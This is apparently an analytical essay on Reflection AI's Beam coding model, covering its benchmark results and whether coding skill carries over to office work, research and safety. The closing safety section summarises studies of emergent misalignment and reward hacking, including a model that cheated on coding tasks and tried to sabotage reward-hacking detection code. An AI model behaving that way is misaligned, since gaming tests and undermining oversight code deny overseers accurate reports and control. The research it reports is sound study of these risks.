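Against rivals, the results were less impressive. When Reflection unveiled Beam, it gave a DeepSWE score of 44.4, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, set beside the leading open models. The later technical report lowers this slightly to 43.3 and gives these scores, in percent:

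| Model | Active parameters | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 43.3 | 80.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 billion | 44.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 95 billion | 51.0 | 86.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 40 billion | 61.0 | 88.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 68.0 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 74.2 | 90.6 |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, Beam beat two American open models, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (63.8) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (56.4).

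Reflection defends Beam as efficient, saying it performs comparably to GLM 5.2 on advanced reasoning benchmarks with a quarter to a third of the computation. Pogorelec points out that this estimate comes from a simple formula, twice the number of active parameters times the average number of tokens generated, which omits the computation needed to process the prompt and run the service. Beam's smaller size may help explain why it trails Kimi K3, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has even fewer active parameters than Beam and scores 31 points higher on DeepSWE.

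One of the largest reinforcement learning runs by an open-model laboratory was not enough to produce a superintelligent autonomous coding system, the first thing Reflection plans to build. The resulting agent still fails more than half the tasks on DeepSWE. It also trails other models, but this does not refute Laskin's view of reinforcement learning, since rivals may have used the same method with better tasks or a stronger starting model.

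## Whether skill at coding extends to other work

Suppose a laboratory did build a superintelligent coding system. It would still have to get from there to the other work people do on computers, and there are at least four routes:

- **Direct transfer:** a model that learns to program well also gets better at other work, without further training.
- **Code as a tool:** the model does other work by writing and running programs.
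- **Reuse of the method:** the laboratory repeats the training that worked for code in one field after another.
- **Faster AI research:** coding agents help to build better AI, which then handles the rest.

Reflection AI promised direct transfer when it wrote that coding abilities would "seamlessly transfer". But its two-step plan is closer to reusing the training method, which requires new tasks and a new source of reward in every field.

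In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, eight months before his company published the essay, Laskin said that a developer needs tasks, an environment where the agent can attempt them, and a way to verify the results at scale, which he thought was perhaps the biggest challenge. He had noticed at Google that nothing in the training method was specific to chat, and concluded that the right data would produce other abilities too. He was less enthusiastic about relying on direct transfer, and said that people training models on mathematics and code in the "hope it generalizes" were "still not really addressing the problem head on".

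Applying the blueprint to accounting would still take much work. A program can check that a set of accounts balances, but accounts that balance can still record a sale in the wrong year. To reward good judgement in such cases, a laboratory would need accountants to grade the work, or a reward model trained on their grades, and would then face the problem Laskin had with Gemini. The laboratory's experience with code would still help, because it could reuse the training software and much of the engineering.

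### Direct transfer

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues tested whether training on code helps language models with other subjects. They trained small models, with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2 percent on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 percent on general knowledge. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would become about 54. Performance on code rose twelvefold. Some skill does transfer, but the gains elsewhere are much smaller than the gain on code.

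That experiment concerned the imitation phase of training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao, Tianyang Liu and colleagues, examines reinforcement learning. They assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields, then compared training models on the field being tested with training them on other fields. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but they needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers connect this to the text models first learn from, which contains plenty of mathematics, code and science and much less of the rest.

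If they are right, reinforcement learning on code mostly helps with subjects the model has already partly learned. That may still cover a lot of office work, since the internet is full of writing about law and marketing. But all six fields tested had answers a computer could check, and none of the problems resembled the tasks people do in a job.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives some support to Laskin's choice of training method. Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li, Tuney Zheng and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight models and found that most of the ones that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced models that generalized well, while training by imitation often made the model lose general abilities.

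Ashvin Nair is less optimistic about reinforcement learning. He worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 before moving to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a December interview, he said that the method as then used "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much", meaning beyond the kinds of task the model was trained on. He thought it could easily make a model the best in the world at those kinds of task.

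His main example comes from programming. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, he would have taken a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school-age programmers, as a sign that AI was solved. OpenAI's models reached that level, and most programming jobs still needed programmers. If skill at contest programming carries over so poorly to ordinary programming, there is reason to doubt that it will carry over to accounting.

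Nair's answer was to add economically useful tasks to the training, which amounts to reusing the method. He did expect some generalization between fields if a laboratory had the data to train on all of them. He also pointed out that most of what a coding agent needs to know is in the code base, while in other jobs it is scattered across conversations and messages, and that better rewards wouldn't fix this. At OpenAI, he spent a year studying graphs of how different training settings interact, and most of what he learned stayed in his head. An agent could not have taken over that job without the same knowledge, however well it reasoned.

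Nair was reporting only his own experience, and a company that specialises in coding has a commercial reason to doubt that one general model will do everything. But the controlled studies also find that coding skill transfers partially and unevenly, so "seamlessly" is too strong.

### Code as a tool

A coding agent might not need to transfer its skills if it can do other work through code. In the launch interview, according to Summify, Laskin argued that code suits language models better than graphical interfaces do. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called coding "the perfect first thing" for language models and agents because code is text, there is a lot of it to learn from, and programmers had already built the tools an agent needs. When an agent changes a program, for example, existing software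 can display the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.

Karpathy contrasted this with slides, where the layout matters and no standard tool shows what has changed. Somebody has to build one before a person can comfortably supervise an agent that edits presentations.

Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation. He had tried using models for text-only tasks, such as rewriting transcripts and picking out clips, and found the results disappointing. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried many techniques to make models write good prompts for spaced repetition, a way of memorising material by reviewing it at growing intervals, and had never been satisfied. Karpathy replied that code is more structured than prose, but admitted that he had no very good answer. The missing reward may be part of the explanation, since no automatic test can distinguish a good memory prompt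 from a dull one.

Karpathy's argument is a good reason to start with code, but it is also a reason not to expect success in other work to follow easily. The more an agent's success depends on features peculiar to code, the less we can infer from it about other work.

Events in 2026 gave more support to Laskin's view. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unexpectedly became popular with the company's own finance and marketing staff. According to the podcast interview *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026), OpenAI said in June that knowledge workers made up roughly 20 percent of Codex's users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work for them. Less than two weeks later, the two products together had 10 million users.

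Codex and ChatGPT Work run on the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Akshay Nathan, who leads core product engineering at OpenAI, gave the example of asking for a retirement calculator in a spreadsheet. Codex shows the user the diffs as the agent edits the file, and ChatGPT Work hides them. Some teams have begun replacing slide decks with interactive websites, which avoids Karpathy's problem with slides because the presentation becomes code.

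So a coding agent can do much office work, at least well enough for people to keep asking it to. The extension was not automatic, since OpenAI had to improve the harness for office documents, plug-ins and ordinary computer programs. The number of users also measures only demand, not whether the work was right. Nathan also discussed why models still struggle when a user asks them for new ideas, and Reflection's definition of superintelligence includes finding better ways of working.

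### Results outside software

The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of quality. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animation and product design. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

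A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents will stay confined to programming, but the cause of the rise is unclear. Better coding may have helped, since an agent can produce a drawing or an animation by writing a program. But the laboratories could also have trained their models directly on design work, or made them larger. Separating these explanations would require training otherwise identical models with and without the coding tasks and comparing their scores on the index.

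Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

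On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That bias is a serious problem for anyone hoping to reuse Laskin's blueprint, because a model often has to act as the judge where no automatic check exists, and a biased judge would reward the agent for writing as it already does.

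Epoch's trial covers one organisation's work, and its standard is demanding. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a piece of work is as good as a professional's, but not whether the worker noticed what mattered, which an employer also wants to know.

Reflection has also tried Beam, which has 501 billion parameters according to Marshall, on work further from software. In a trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can manage small businesses, Beam ran a vending business. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents in its earlier vending projects chose products, prices and suppliers. Customers could request new products over Slack, and an agent could pay Andon to restock the machine. By the time of that report, Andon had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched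 an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the idea grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

A vending business looks like a promising place to apply the blueprint because an agent can try to raise a number, profit, but feedback is slower than in coding. Beam usually finished an attempt at a coding task within minutes, while a new price may need days of sales before anyone can tell whether it was a good idea. Trying the same decision a hundred times would take a hundred comparable shops or a simulation of one, and an agent trained in a simulation may learn to exploit its simulated customers. Profit is also an incomplete measure of how well the business is run, since an agent could raise it for a while by refusing refunds.

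Beam's trial can show whether the model can handle a long, untidy job, but not whether it learned this from code, because its training also included other kinds of work.

### Coding agents as AI researchers

Faster AI research would avoid much of this difficulty. Coding agents would not need to be good at accounting if they could help researchers invent a system that was.

Laskin does not rely on this route much. In the 2024 interview he said that a smarter AI could save him time as a researcher, so something close to digital AGI would help Reflection reach digital AGI much faster. He called this "kind of circular" and moved on. The March 2025 essay lists "iterative self-improvement" among the breakthroughs that autonomous coding needs, and one of his examples of a move 37 in code was a better neural network design. But step two of the plan is to expand to other work, not to automate Reflection's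 research.

Evidence from the largest laboratories is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a weakness if models tend to favour their own work. Still, flaws in the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

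If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, a speedup of 35 percent rather than 26. The real effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, if Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), an article by the news site Decrypt, adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

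The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer work in mind, or he may have been counting help that does not show up as a faster trend. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements.

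Laskin mentioned one reason why good coding agents might not speed up research much. If the largest models take months and billions of dollars to train, he asked in 2024, "how many experiments can you really run?" He meant that the field still had plenty left to optimise. But the limit on experiments also applies to coding agents, which can prepare an experiment in an afternoon and then have to wait for chips to run it.

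### Safety as reliability

An agent that can do most work on a computer can also do a lot of damage there. Laskin said in 2024 that "safety is reliability". He considered a system that breaks things on your computer unsafe, and said people want agents that work and do what their users intend. He called this a utilitarian kind of safety. He was also interested in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and mentioned the possibility of finding and suppressing the parts involved in lying.

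This is a sensible view of ordinary accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is unsafe because it is unreliable, and better training on the task should help. It is less clear whether training an agent to succeed at coding tasks will make it safe in other kinds of work, because bad behaviour can transfer too.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and does not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as malicious advice or the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests in the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security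 class. Because the code was the same, the misaligned answers seem to have come from what writing it implied about the assistant's intentions.

Few companies would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. Reward hacking is a more realistic danger, since Reflection's report describes Beam finding new hacks throughout training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating.

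The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat made it behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The researchers had made it easy for the model to discover ways to cheat, so the results do not estimate how often this happens in normal training, but they do show that learning to cheat on code can affect a model's behaviour well outside the task.

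Laskin's definition is consistent with these results, because a model that sabotages its user's work is not doing what the user intended. But a developer can't measure that kind of reliability by counting passed tests, because the cheating model passed its tests very reliably.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacks was an effective remedy, as was more varied safety training. Reflection does a version of the first when it withdraws credit from attempts that its judge flags, though this depends on the judge noticing the hack. In a stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the security class, the idea is that the model no longer has to learn that it is the sort of system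 that deceives people.

A little further training sometimes repairs a misaligned model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in affected models by training them on a few hundred harmless examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

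Good behaviour can transfer from one kind of task to another, depending on how developers teach it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company that has made its agent trustworthy with code would have to check it again before trusting it with accounting.
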